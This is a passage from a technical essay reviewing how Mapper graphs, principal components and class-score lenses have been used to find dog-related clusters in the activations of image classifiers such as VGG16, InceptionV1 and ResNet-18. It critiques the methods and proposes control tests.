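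*Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks* (2018) also applied Mapper to VGG16, but it used the network's weights as data points and found a circle in most layers. Each point is a small filter rather than an image, so a graph of these points can't contain a dog region.

### The direction of greatest variance

The first principal component is the direction w, of length 1, along which the scores vary most. It maximizes

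Var(w) = (1/n) Σ ⟨xᵢ − μ, w⟩²

where μ is the average of the n activation vectors. The second component does the same among the directions perpendicular to the first. As a lens, a component gives each image its position along w, exactly as the dog axis does, and only the choice of w differs. Since w and −w have the same variance, the sign is arbitrary.

The formula doesn't use any information about which images show dogs. In the earlier example with eight images, the variance is 5 in every direction, including along the dog axis and the axis from legs to heads, so the first principal component could point in any direction. If the heads and legs move from heights 3 and −3 to 4 and −4, the variance along the axis from legs to heads rises to 8.5, and that axis becomes the first component. If they move to 2 and −2 instead, the variance along it falls to 2.5, and the first component is the dog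 axis. The dogs' scores on the dog axis are the same in all three cases.

The proportion of dogs in the images also affects which components PCA finds. For data in two groups, the variance along any direction is the average variance within the groups plus p(1 − p)g², where p is the share of dogs and g is the gap between the two group averages. Half of Goldfarb's images show dogs, which puts p(1 − p) at its maximum. If only 1% did, the same gap would add about a twenty-fifth as much to the variance. Equal numbers of cats and dogs therefore make a principal component more likely to separate them, though lighting, background or the size of the animal in the picture could still produce more variance.

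Principal components track classes in some networks. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, trained simple classifiers on the principal components of a ResNet-18 network's activations for CIFAR-10, a data set with ten classes. In the last three of the network's eight blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the network's accuracy. In the early blocks, a linear classifier kept improving as they added components with very little variance. This suggests that principal components make better lenses in late layers, which Goldfarb used. But three components can jointly separate ten classes without any one of them separating dogs from everything else.

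The components also depend on which images are used to compute them. *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex* (Bao, She and colleagues, 2020) builds a map of objects from the principal components of another image network, AlexNet. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* uses a similar map, which plots 1,593 object images on the first two components. Faces, animals and fruits fall in different sectors, and cats and dogs would presumably share the animal sector. Goldfarb's images contain no fruit, so their components must reflect some other difference.

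### Five thousand images and 100,000 numbers

Goldfarb took 500 images for each of five cat breeds and five dog breeds. "Breed" is used loosely, since the results include cougars, which ImageNet's *browse synsets* page puts in one class with pumas, mountain lions and panthers.

Each image became one point whose coordinates were the activation values from the thirteenth convolutional layer and the third fully connected layer. The convolutional layer produces 512 values at each of 196 positions, or 100,352 in all. The fully connected layer, the network's last, adds 1,000 more, one score per class.

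Goldfarb kept the positions separate instead of averaging over them. A dog on the left of a picture and the same dog on the right activate different coordinates, so the two pictures may lie far apart. The position of an animal that fills the frame varies less, which may help close-ups cluster regardless of what the network recognizes.

The source of the images is also unclear. Goldfarb calls them validation images, meaning images set aside for testing. But *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the validation set has 50,000 images for 1,000 classes, or about 50 per class. Most of the 500 per breed must have come from elsewhere, quite possibly from VGG16's training images. A network usually separates its training images more cleanly than new ones, so a tidy graph of them would be weaker evidence.

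### The settings

Goldfarb measured distance with the variance-normalized Euclidean metric, which divides the difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation σᵢ:

d(x, y) = √(Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / σᵢ²)

On average, every coordinate that varies then contributes equally to the squared distance. The 1,000 class scores make up only about 1% of the total, so the clusters mostly reflect the convolutional layer rather than the network's output. The drawback is that a channel with weak, erratic responses counts as much as one that responds strongly to snouts.

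Goldfarb used a resolution of 50 intervals and a gain of 3. *Improved understanding of aqueous solubility modeling through topological data analysis* (Pirashvili, Steinberg and colleagues, 2018) gives the overlap in Ayasdi, the commercial program used to make the graph, as 1 − 1/gain. A gain of 3 therefore gives an overlap of two thirds, so nearly every lens value falls into three intervals.

Goldfarb writes "PCA lenses" without saying how many. With one lens, each slice would hold about 290 images on average. With two, the cover would have 2,500 rectangles averaging about 17 images each, and one image could appear in nine nodes. A conspicuous patch of nodes might then contain only a few different images.

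Goldfarb also omits the clustering rule. *Topological scoring of protein interaction networks* describes Ayasdi's method as single-linkage clustering with a fixed rule for the joining distance. Goldfarb reports neither the distance nor a reason for choosing 50 and 3. Users of the program sometimes pick settings because the graph looks informative. In *Multidimensional endotyping in patients with severe asthma reveals inflammatory heterogeneity*, which used the same metric, the researchers chose a resolution and gain that let them identify patient subgroups, but they also had a separate set of patients for validation.

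### Caged cougars and close-up Persians

Goldfarb coloured the nodes by how often VGG16 classified their images correctly, from blue for low accuracy to red for high. A blue cluster in the middle of the graph included images of several caged cougars and panthers, which VGG16 had labelled as chimpanzees and other apes. Goldfarb hypothesised that the training set contained many images of chimpanzees in zoos, so the network learned to associate cages with primates. To correct this, Goldfarb proposed adding images of caged big cats to the training set.

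A red cluster at the top left included close-ups of Persian cats against plain backgrounds. Goldfarb attributes this to the lack of distractions, which left the cat as the network's only source of information. The pictures also share a layout, so comparing activations position by position might also have grouped them together.

The slicing didn't force the misclassified images together, because accuracy was not the lens. But a patch of blue nodes could form because VGG16 does badly on one class whose images lie close together. Comparing caged cougars with other cougars would show whether the cage affects accuracy beyond the difficulty of the class.

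Some of the errors may also be in the labels. Kisel and colleagues found that another network, OpenCLIP, classified 23.8% of the training images labelled "tiger cat" as tigers, and they consider this a reliable estimate of the share that really are tigers. OpenCLIP classified another 57.2% as tabby cats, a class that overlaps with tiger cats. Goldfarb's data include tiger cats, so some blue nodes may contain tigers that VGG16 identified correctly.

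### Evidence for the cage

Goldfarb used heat maps to see which parts of a picture produced the highest activations. In one picture of a cat, the highest activations were at the eyes and stripes. In a picture of a tiger cat they were at a wheelbarrow, and in a picture of an Egyptian cat they were at a scarf. In a picture of a caged cougar, they were much more at the cage than at the animal.

Goldfarb calls this "actual proof" that the activations were focused on other objects. It is good evidence of where the activations were high, but it doesn't show that the cage caused the label "chimpanzee". VGG16 might respond strongly to bars in any picture and base the label on the cougar's face. Wheelbarrows are also an ImageNet class, so a strong response to one isn't necessarily a mistake. Digitally removing the bars and running the picture again would be a more direct test.

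Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, developed a way to test such claims on real photographs. They call a feature harmful if it can trigger a class when the object is absent, as when a bird feeder alone makes a network predict "hummingbird". They also used principal components, but computed them separately for the training images of each class, after weighting the activations by their effect on that class's score. The components pick out subgroups within a class, such as the 15% of hummingbird pictures with a visible feeder. One person looked through the components and a second checked the findings, leaving 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

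For 100 of these features, they collected 75 photographs each that showed the feature without the object. They used AUROC to measure how well a network's score for the object's class separates pictures of the object from these photographs. A network that doesn't rely on the feature should have an AUROC close to 1. The network they had used to find the features averaged 0.63, and several stronger ones reached around 0.9. These numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it.

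The equivalent test for Goldfarb's hypothesis would use photographs of empty cages. If VGG16 often labelled them "chimpanzee", the cage alone would be enough to trigger the mistake. Counting the chimpanzees behind bars in the training set would test the other half of the hypothesis. *SpurLens* (2025) provides some evidence that enclosures affect other models. It measured how background objects affect models that take both images and text, and one model's accuracy at recognizing sloth bears was 10 percentage points higher when a fence was present. That was the largest gap among 32 candidate objects, though, so chance may account for some of it.

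Goldfarb also built a graph from raw pixels, using 2,000 random ImageNet images and 5,000 pixel values, and coloured it by the density of "problematic" labels, those that came up at least three times with accuracy below 40%. Images with these labels gathered in roughly four areas, which featured cluttered backgrounds, glare, chameleons mistaken for green lizards, and shadows or weak colours. In the activation graphs, the errors formed a single dense area. The pixel graph shows that recognizable groups can appear without any activations in the data, but it doesn't show that pixels are better for this purpose, because the activation graphs used different images. Goldfarb also gave each image an extra feature marking whether its label was problematic, which would have pushed the problematic images together if the distance calculation included it.

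### Testing for a dog region

Half of the 5,000 images show dogs, but the groups and heat maps that Goldfarb describes from the activation data all concern cats, so the study gives no evidence for or against a dog region. Colouring the existing graph by species would have been an easy first step in looking for one.

Goldfarb identified clusters by eye, without a rule for what counts as a region, and did not report the number of images in each cluster. The next step would be to choose a rule before looking at the graph. For example, a region could be the largest connected set of nodes in which at least 90% of the images are dogs.

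Describing the result would require two numbers, the share of images in the region that show dogs (purity) and the share of all dog images that the region contains. A region of 100 images, all of dogs, has perfect purity but contains only 4% of the 2,500 dog images, while the whole graph contains all of them but has a purity of 50%. Each image should count once, even if it appears in several nodes.

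Small nodes can contain only one species by chance. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, about one in eight nodes with three images would be all dogs even if the labels were random. To account for this, one could keep the graph fixed, shuffle the species labels among the images a thousand times, and count how often the largest region is at least as big as the one found with the real labels.

Beating shuffled labels is easy, because dogs and cats differ in pose and surroundings, so even raw pixels might separate them to some extent. The same procedure should therefore also be run on the pixels of the same 5,000 images and on the activations of an untrained VGG16 with random weights. If the trained network's region is no purer or larger than the regions from these controls, training didn't create it. A simple clustering of the activations, without a lens, would show whether Mapper adds anything.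 Leaving out the 1,000 class scores would also help, because they include scores for dog breeds.

Five breeds are a narrow sample of dogs. Five separate regions, one per breed, would suggest that this layer groups images by breed, at least under this lens. A single connected region would be better evidence that the region represents dogs in general. If it does, new images of the more than one hundred other dog breeds in ImageNet should also land there. Images of wolves and foxes would show where the region ends. Any claim should also hold under other reasonable settings.

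Finally, the region should reappear in images that were not used to find it. Nielson, Paquette and colleagues (2015) made similar checks in *Topological data analysis for discovery in preclinical spinal cord injury*, which used Ayasdi graphs of injured laboratory animals. In one graph they found a harmful effect of the drug methylprednisolone after neck injuries, and statistical tests on the full drug trial supported it. The effect did not appear in 72 animals with injuries lower down the spine, although the different injury site may explain that. In those 72 animals, high blood pressure during surgery was associated with poor recovery, and this pattern also appeared in a separate set of 154 animals.

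## Dog legs, faces and fur in InceptionV1 through activation strength

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, made Mapper graphs of InceptionV1, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest. They used the length of the activation vector as the lens and found two branches and a loop involving dog legs, dog faces and fur. TopoAct is also their program for exploring such graphs in a web browser. The study appeared in *Computer Graphics Forum* in 2021, with further examples from another image network and from the language model BERT.

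### One patch per photograph

Rathore and colleagues ran 300,000 ImageNet images, 300 from each of the 1,000 classes, through a trained InceptionV1 and recorded the activations in nine layers (3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b). In each layer they kept one activation vector per image, from a randomly chosen patch away from the edges. Layer 4c produces 196 activation vectors per image, one for each position, so they kept about 0.5% of them. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues had sampled a million images in the same way for *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019).

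Because of this sampling, body parts can appear separately. Dog breeds make up nearly 12% of the classes, so about 35,000 of the images show dogs, and each contributes an ear, a leg, some fur or part of the background, such as a sofa. If ears filled 5% of the positions in these images, the sample would contain about 1,750 dog ears, enough to form a cluster. Averaging over all positions in each image would mix the dog's ears with its legs and the background, so no cluster of ears could form.

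The drawback is that the data never include both the ear and the leg of the same dog. The graph can connect an ear node to a leg node only through patches with similar activations, and it has no information about which parts belong to the same animal. The class labels are also less reliable because they describe the whole photograph, so a patch of lawn from a picture of a spaniel still has the label "spaniel".

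Rathore and colleagues built each graph with 70 intervals, an overlap of 20%, 30% or 50%, and DBSCAN with a minimum of five points. They set the DBSCAN radius ε in two ways. In the first, they fixed it at 1,000 in every layer. In the second, they sorted the distances from each point to its fifth-nearest neighbour and took ε from the bend in the resulting curve, which gave 1,330 in layer 4c, 980 in 4d and 790 in 5a. They made 54 graphs in total, one for each combination of three overlaps, two ways of setting ε and nine layers.

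### What the norm measures

The norm measures how strongly the layer responds to a patch. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses it to scale the patches in its diagrams of InceptionV1, so larger patches mark stronger responses.

Rathore and colleagues say little about why they chose the norm as their lens. They note that other lenses are possible, and they address the concern that in hundreds of dimensions all the norms might be too similar to separate the patches. In each layer, the norms had a bell-shaped distribution with long tails and a reasonably large variance. This shows that the norm can divide the patches into slices, but not that the slices are related to what the patches depict.

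The norm doesn't identify a concept because it ignores direction. The vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) both have norm 5, so they fall into the same slice even if one is the response to a dog's ear and the other to a wheel. Rotating the whole cloud of points about the origin changes neither the norms nor the distances between points, so the Mapper graph stays the same whichever way the dog axis ends up pointing.

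Any separation of ears from wheels within a slice must therefore come from the clustering. Two vectors of the same norm r, at an angle θ to each other, are this far apart:

‖x − y‖ = 2r sin(θ/2)

At 30% overlap, each of the 70 intervals covers about 2% of the range of norms. Except near zero, the vectors in one interval have almost the same length, so clustering them by distance amounts to clustering them by direction. This is why a lens that ignores direction can still lead to groups of similar features.

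The formula also explains why branches are likely with this lens. Suppose ears and wheels lie in directions 40° apart. The distance between them is 684 at norm 1,000 and 2,736 at norm 4,000. With ε at 1,330, the weak responses can link directly, but the strong ones can link only through points between them. The graph may therefore start as one cluster and fork as the norm rises, even though the angle stays the same. Such a fork is evidence that the two features have different directions, but its position depends on ε and doesn't mark a strength at which the network begins to distinguish them.

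### Turning a cluster into a picture

A cluster of 512-dimensional vectors has no obvious meaning to a person, so Rathore and colleagues used feature visualisation to give each one a picture. The procedure starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels so that the network's response, h, becomes more like a chosen activation vector, v. Carter and colleagues had introduced the score that the adjustments try to increase:

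(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

The inner product h · v equals ‖h‖ ‖v‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so the score simplifies to ‖h‖ ‖v‖ cosⁿ⁺¹ θ. With n = 0, an image could score well by producing a very long vector that points only roughly in the right direction. A larger n puts more weight on matching the direction. The procedure also shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly as it runs, because without such constraints it often produces fine-grained noise that activates the network but is unrecognizable.

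Making v ten times longer multiplies every image's score by ten, so the same image still scores highest. The picture therefore represents the direction of v but not its length, which is the only property the lens used.

For each node, the program averages the activation vectors and shows a picture of the average, along with the node's three most common classes and up to five photographs from each. The average can mislead when a node contains two groups, like the heads and legs in the earlier example with eight images. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pictures are abstract and hard to interpret.

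### Legs and faces in layer 4c

One branch in layer 4c starts at a node of 381 activation vectors, whose most common classes are rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs. Two arms lead away from it. In one, the average pictures resemble animal legs, and the most common classes include various breeds of dogs and horses. In the other, the average pictures resemble distorted human faces. The class names in this arm don't suggest faces, but the example photographs all contain people, mostly in close-up.

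Rathore and colleagues explain the mixed node by noting that the photographs of rugby players and elephants show both legs and faces, while those of wigs show faces. But each photograph contributed only one patch, which might show a jersey or a trunk, so the explanation could be tested by showing the sampled patches instead of the whole photographs. The mixture could also come from the lens. If the vectors in the node are shorter than those in the graph's arms, legs and faces might be together there only because weak responses lie close together.

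The leg arm contains both dog legs and horse legs, so it doesn't separate dogs from horses. This suggests that the layer represents legs in much the same way whichever animal they belong to, which makes the arm better evidence for a leg feature than for a dog concept. The other arm consists of human faces, so the split isn't between two parts of a dog.

### Birds and mammals in layer 5a

Layer 5a, later in the network, has a branch closer to an animal category. The branch starts at a node of 398 vectors from pictures of birds and dogs, such as oystercatchers and Brittany spaniels. The average picture combines the left profile of a bird with the right profile of a dog-like face.

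One arm contains mostly birds, including bee-eaters, robins and lorikeets, and its pictures show a left eye and a beak in varying colours. The other contains mostly mammals, including dog breeds, wolves and foxes, and its pictures show eyes and snouts.

This arm is the closest to a dog region among the examples, but it includes wolves and foxes, so "dog-like face" would be a better label than "dog". Measuring its purity would require the share of dog patches in each node, but Rathore and colleagues describe the arm only by its leading classes.

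Both this node and the one in layer 4c contain about 0.13% of the sampled patches. Some nodes are much larger, because the intervals have equal width and most norms lie near the middle of the bell curve. These nodes can contain thousands of vectors, so their three most common classes give little information about them. Rathore and colleagues suggest using narrower intervals where the points are crowded, so that each contains about the same number, but left this for future work. Their examples come from relatively small nodes, where the average pictures are clearer. The large nodes might contain many more dogs that are harder to recognize.

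### A loop of fur, noses, ears and eyes

In layer 4d, six clusters form a loop, and the leading classes in all six include dog breeds and foxes. The first cluster's picture shows the colour and texture of fur. The second shows fur with a dark spot and a swirling pattern, which Rathore and colleagues think may be the area around the nose. The third and fourth show ears. The fifth is unclear and covers a wider range of animals, including Siamese cats and hogs. The sixth shows eyes and noses, with dog heads seen from the front and the side.

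The parts in the loop differ little in activation strength. At 30% overlap, only neighbouring intervals share points, so each edge of the loop joins clusters in adjacent intervals. The loop has six nodes, so it can rise by at most three intervals before coming back down. It therefore spans at most four intervals, which together cover about 6% of the range of norms. The lens did little to separate fur from ears and eyes, and the clustering separated them by direction. As in the noisy circle, two chains of clusters connect the weakest responses in the loop to the strongest.

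The loop shows why looking for a single region might be a mistake. If a layer represents a dog as fur, ears, eyes and a nose, each with its own direction, the patches from one photograph should fall in several nodes. A node with a high share of dogs would then reveal only one part of the representation.

Rathore and colleagues found a similar loop for birds in layer 5a, which passes through faces, bodies and legs. One of its clusters also contains leopards and jaguars, apparently because their coats resemble the feathers of partridges and ruffed grouse. The fur clusters could likewise reflect texture rather than animals. Patches of fur coats or shaggy rugs would be a good way to test this.

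TopoAct draws an edge between two clusters if they share even one vector, and removing any edge of a loop breaks it. To show how much two clusters overlap, TopoAct draws thicker edges for higher values of the Jaccard index, which is the number of vectors in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them. Two clusters of 100 vectors with one in common have an index of 1/199, or about 0.005. Users can hide edges below a chosen index to check whether a loop remains without its weakest edges.

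The radius, ε, also matters. The loop comes from a graph with ε fixed at 1,000, and the other rule gave 980 for the same layer. A loop that disappeared when ε changed by 2% would be hard to take seriously. The examples in layers 4c and 5a would have to persist across larger changes to appear under both rules, which give 1,330 and 1,000 in one layer and 790 and 1,000 in the other. Rathore and colleagues present each structure at one setting. They also warn about confirmation bias, since users can adjust the settings until they see what they want to see. With 54 graphs to browse, there are many chances to find a branch that makes sense.

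### The comparison with t-SNE and UMAP

Rathore and colleagues argue that Mapper reveals branches and loops that two-dimensional projections tend to miss. To show this, they projected all 300,000 vectors from layer 4c with t-SNE and UMAP and highlighted those from the leg and face branch. In both projections, the highlighted points were scattered over the whole picture, with no visible fork.

This result is surprising because both methods are designed to keep near neighbours together. If the leg patches form a tight cluster in 512 dimensions, most of them should stay close in the plane. The projections may have distorted the data, or the clusters may be loose. DBSCAN can join distant points through a chain of intermediate ones, and it searches for neighbours only within a slice, so a leg patch's nearest neighbours may be in a different slice and a different node.

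To help decide between these explanations, one could find the 20 nearest neighbours in the full space of each vector in the leg arm and count how many are also in the arm. A high share would suggest that the projections lost a real group, while a low share would suggest that Mapper had joined vectors that weren't particularly close.

The comparison also doesn't rule out using UMAP to separate legs from faces. Carter and colleagues used it to map layer 4c from a million patches, averaging the vectors in each cell of a grid and drawing a picture of each average. Animal heads appear at the top left, with fur and the backs of four-legged animals below them, then legs and feet, and then bare ground. People are on the other side of the map. Carter and colleagues describe the animal heads more as a collection of generic mammal parts, such as eyes, fur and noses, than as different animals.

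This map supports the finding that layer 4c distinguishes legs from faces, using a different method and a larger sample. It also means that Mapper wasn't needed to discover the distinction. Mapper does add explicit connections between clusters, though the claimed connection between legs and faces at a particular node has the least support.

### The 86,000 neighbours

Rathore and colleagues also checked the leg and face branch with principal components. When they plotted only the vectors from the branch, its two arms lay along two distinct directions. A plot of all 300,000 vectors from the layer showed no branches or clusters. They then computed principal components for the roughly 86,000 vectors inside the smallest box around the branch. In this plot, the vectors from the branch formed clusters that could be separated from their neighbours. They concluded that the branch is "not spurious".

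As with the dog lens, projecting the points can't increase the distances between them, so groups that are apart in the plot are also apart in the full space. The check would have failed if the vectors from both arms had been spread among all the others.

But it isn't an independent test, because Mapper chose the highlighted points by their position in the same space. If points fill a disc evenly and someone colours two small patches of them, the coloured points will look like two separate groups, even though the data contain no gap around them and no fork between them. Similarly, DBSCAN puts two groups of vectors in different clusters because they are apart within a slice, so finding them apart again in a plot of the same vectors adds little evidence.

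The plot of the branch on its own is an even easier test, because a large gap between two selected groups tends to dominate the principal components. The box contains 29% of the layer's vectors, many of which may be far from the branch, so it isn't a close neighbourhood.

New patches would better test the names "leg" and "face". They could come from each photograph's many unused positions in layer 4c or, better still, from new photographs. One could assign each new patch to its nearest cluster, then ask people who don't know the assignments to label the patches as legs, faces or neither. If the labels matched the arms, the names would be well supported.

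Testing the fork itself would require repeating the whole procedure. One could run Mapper on several new samples and count how often legs and faces meet at one node. One could also shuffle each channel's values among the patches, independently of the other channels, which keeps each channel's range of values but destroys the combinations that make up a leg or a face. If the shuffled data produced as many branches as the real data, the number of branches would not be evidence of what the network learned, though the contents of the nodes still might be.

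### Deer and horses in ResNet-18

For a second network, Rathore and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. In the last layer, a node containing both deer and horses splits into two arms, one for each animal. No earlier layer showed such a clear split, so they concluded that the graph shows the layer where the network first starts to tell the two animals apart. They suggest that developers could use this to decide where to widen a network or which classes need more training images.

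According to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), these branches suggest that the results are not specific to one data set or architecture. That seems right for the branches, though the geometry of the norm should produce them in any layer where the activations of different classes point in different directions. The settings also varied between examples. The deer and horses split with 40 intervals and 20% overlap, while a similar split between frogs and cats in the same layer used 100 intervals and 40% overlap.

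A missing branch is weaker evidence than a visible one, because deer and horses could already be distinct in an earlier layer but too close together for the chosen ε, or hidden among patches of grass and sky. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (Purvine, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study with some of the same researchers, suggests that the choice of patches matters. The researchers again used the norm as the lens on ResNet-18, with all 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10. With random patches, the classes separated clearly in layer 16, the last convolutional layer. When they instead chose the patch with the most foreground in each image, notable splits already appeared in layer 15.

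So the layer where classes first separate depends partly on which patches go into the graph. Part of the difference may come from the clustering, because its radius in layer 15 was 4.22 for random patches and 8.50 for foreground patches. Patches chosen for their background also separated by class in layers 15 and 16. Purvine and colleagues infer that background pixels probably help separate the classes, as grass might help with dogs. But in such small images, a late-layer patch chosen for its background may still contain information about the animal.

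Using every patch instead of one random patch per image gave similar branches, which supports the sampling in *TopoAct*, at least for this network. In both cases, nodes with mixed classes and low norms lay in the middle of the graph, and arms with single classes and higher norms extended outward. This pattern is expected from the distance formula when classes have different directions, because shorter vectors lie closer together. The match between arms and classes is still a finding about the network, since neither the lens nor the clustering used the labels.

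The separation was far from complete. Purvine and colleagues define the purity of a node as 1 divided by the number of classes in it, and average this over the nodes and patches of each class. For all ten classes, including dogs, the average stayed below 0.6. Purity doesn't depend on the proportions of the classes, so a node with 99 dogs and one cat has a purity of only 0.5, the same as a node with 50 of each. The share of dogs in each node would distinguish between the two.

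### Dog neurons in the same network

Researchers had also found dog features in InceptionV1 without Mapper, by studying its neurons one at a time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron that responds to dog heads in any pose, and trace how the network builds such a response. Over three layers, two mirrored sets of neurons detect heads facing left and right, respectively. The two sets inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also describes detectors in this network for snouts, fur and several kinds of floppy ears.

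These are much the same parts as in the loop in layer 4d, which makes the loop's clusters more believable. The two results are not fully independent, because both approaches use feature visualisation to decide what a vector or neuron represents. But Olah and colleagues also have evidence from the weights between neurons, which show how earlier features for eyes, snouts and fur combine into a head. A Mapper graph has no information about weights, so an edge between a fur cluster and a nose cluster means that they share patches, not that the network computes one from the other.

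Mapper has an advantage where neurons respond to several concepts. InceptionV1 has a neuron in layer 4e that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also found a neuron in layer 4c that detects cars, and that the next layer, 4d, spreads this feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Using one of those neurons as a lens could therefore put cars among the dogs, though Mapper can separate them again by clustering on the whole activation vector. The leading classes that Rathore and colleagues report for the loop in layer 4d are all animals.

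Flipping photographs of dogs also provides a test that needs no new labels, since it turns left-facing heads into right-facing ones. The head patches from a photograph and its mirror image should tend to land in different clusters in layers that keep the two directions apart, and should land in the same cluster in layers dominated by neurons that respond to both. If a Mapper graph didn't show this change between layers, its clusters would be missing a distinction that Olah and colleagues found in the network's weights.

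## A classifier's own class scores as lenses

A classifier's last layer computes one score for each named class, so the score for "dog" is a concept lens that needs no separate probe. The neurons in InceptionV1's middle layers, by contrast, have no labels, so finding the dog-head neurons required looking at many pictures.

### The dog logit

Let h be the activation vector of the last hidden layer, just before the output. The network's raw score for "dog", called the dog logit, is

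z_dog = ⟨w_dog, h⟩ + b_dog

The network learns the weight vector w_dog and the number b_dog during training. The logit is the position of h along the direction w_dog, multiplied by ‖w_dog‖ and shifted by b_dog. It gives the same slices as a dog axis pointing along w_dog if the cover's intervals are scaled and shifted to match.

A dog probe can respond to grass even if the network doesn't use grass to classify images. The class weights compute the network's output, so if lawns without dogs have high dog logits, the network is using grass as evidence for dogs.

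The logit has a less obvious flaw. The network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_dog = exp(z_dog) / Σ exp(z_k)

where the sum runs over all classes k. Adding the same vector u to every class's weights adds ⟨u, h⟩ to every logit. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so no probability changes. Two networks can therefore agree on every prediction and still rank images differently by dog logit. Subtracting the average logit over all classes removes this ambiguity.

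### From logits to probabilities

Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 5 for dog, 4 for wolf and 1 for cat. The dog probability is about 0.72. A second picture has the same dog and cat logits but a wolf logit of 6, which lowers its dog probability to about 0.27. A logit lens puts the two pictures in the same slice, while a probability lens puts them far apart.

Conversely, a picture with little evidence for any class can fall in the same slice as a clear picture of a dog. Logits of −1, −2 and −5 also give a dog probability of 0.72, because the probability depends only on the differences between logits.

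Probabilities also crowd together at the ends of their range. Let m be the dog logit minus log Σ exp(z_k), with the sum now over the rival classes only. Then

p_dog = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

which lies between 0.1 and 0.9 only if m is between about −2.2 and 2.2. If ten equal intervals cover the range from 0 to 1, eight of them go to this narrow band, and a confident network leaves them almost empty. Using m as the lens keeps the comparison with wolves and cats but spreads the images out.

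*Statistical analysis of Mapper for stochastic and multivariate filters* (2019) develops the theory for lenses that must be estimated from data, including class probabilities from any classifier. According to the paper, the resulting graph would show the data layered by the classifier's confidence. A dog region in such a graph therefore contains pictures that the classifier confidently labels "dog", whether or not they show dogs.

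### One lens for 118 breeds

ImageNet has no general dog class, only breeds, so a dog lens for an ImageNet classifier has to combine the 118 breed scores. Two simple options are adding up the breeds' probabilities and taking the largest breed logit. The table compares them for a network with two breeds and a wolf class.

| Logits (breed A, breed B, wolf) | Sum of breed probabilities | Largest breed logit |
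|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 4 | 0.84 | 5 |
| 5, 0, 4 | 0.73 | 5 |
| 5, 5, 6 | 0.42 | 5 |

In the first row, the network can't tell the breeds apart and gives each a probability of 0.42. The sum correctly ranks this picture as the most dog-like of the three. The largest single probability would rank it below the second picture, where one breed is clearly the most probable. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) describes the same problem, in which probability spreads across visually similar classes, and proposes using the largest logit instead. On ImageNet, the largest logit worked better than the largest probability, but the task was to detect images from outside the training classes, and the maximum was taken over all classes, not just dog breeds.

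The largest breed logit ignores the wolf class, so it gives all three pictures the same value. It also ignores every breed except the top one. A compromise is log Σ exp(z_k), summed over the breeds. It is at least as large as the largest breed logit and exceeds it by at most log 118, or about 4.8. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the "negative energy", which is the same formula summed over all classes, as a smooth approximation of the largest logit.

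The summed probability of the dog breeds is useful for checking whether the network classifies an input as a dog rather than anything else, while the largest breed logit shows how strong the evidence for some breed is, even if "wolf" has a higher logit.

The largest breed logit can increase along one direction for terriers and another for huskies, whereas a single dog logit has only one direction. The largest breed logit exceeds a threshold at points beyond at least one of 118 hyperplanes, one for each breed. Nearby points still get similar values, because two values differ by at most the distance between the points times the length of the longest breed weight vector.

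### Splitting on one class at a time

Keeping the breeds separate would give 118 lenses, far too many for standard Mapper. Even ten lenses with ten intervals each make ten billion boxes, nearly all of them empty. *Steinhaus Filtration and Stable Paths in the Mapper* (2019) faced this problem with a classifier for ten kinds of clothing, and used UMAP to reduce the ten probabilities to two numbers. That makes the graph manageable, but the new coordinates no longer stand for particular classes.

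*Topological structure of complex predictions* (Liu, Dey and Gleich, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) presents graph-based topological data analysis (GTDA), a method that uses every class probability as a lens but splits the data along only one at a time.

1. Link each image to its five nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer.
2. Smooth the probabilities. Ten times over, set each image's values to half its original probabilities plus half the average of its neighbours' current values. Then rescale each class to run from 0 to 1.
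3. Take a connected piece of this neighbour graph and find the class whose values vary most within it. Cut that range into two halves that overlap slightly.
4. Within each half, images that still connect through chains of neighbours form a new piece. Go back to step 3 for any piece with more than 25 images, unless its values hardly vary for any class.
5. Merge pieces of five or fewer images into a nearby piece. Each remaining piece becomes a node, and an edge joins any two nodes that share an image.
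6. If a group of connected nodes has five or fewer members, attach it to a nearby group with an extra edge.

Suppose a piece has dog values from 0.2 to 0.9 and wolf values from 0 to 0.6, with less variation in every other class. GTDA cuts at a dog value of 0.55. In the upper half, dog values span only 0.35. If wolf values there still run from 0 to 0.4, the next cut uses the wolf lens. The cover therefore becomes finer only where predictions change. *Machine Learning Model Explanation Apparatus and Methods*, a patent from the US national laboratory PNNL, also replaces Mapper's usual cover with one designed for model predictions.

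Liu and colleagues call the result a Reeb network because it approximates a version of the Reeb graph with several lenses. Edges from step 5 join nodes that share images, as in Mapper, while edges from step 6 join nodes that may share none. GTDA also needs no joining distance, although the number of neighbours in step 1 serves a similar purpose.

The smoothing matters most for interpreting the graph. Half of an image's final value comes from its own prediction, a quarter from its neighbours' predictions, an eighth from images two links away, and so on. If the network is certain that one picture shows a truck, but equally certain that all the pictures around it show springer spaniels, the truck picture's springer value is a little under 0.5 before rescaling. The lens therefore combines the network's output with the geometry of the hidden layer, and it moves unusual predictions closer to those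 of nearby images before any cutting.

### Springers and mislabelled cars

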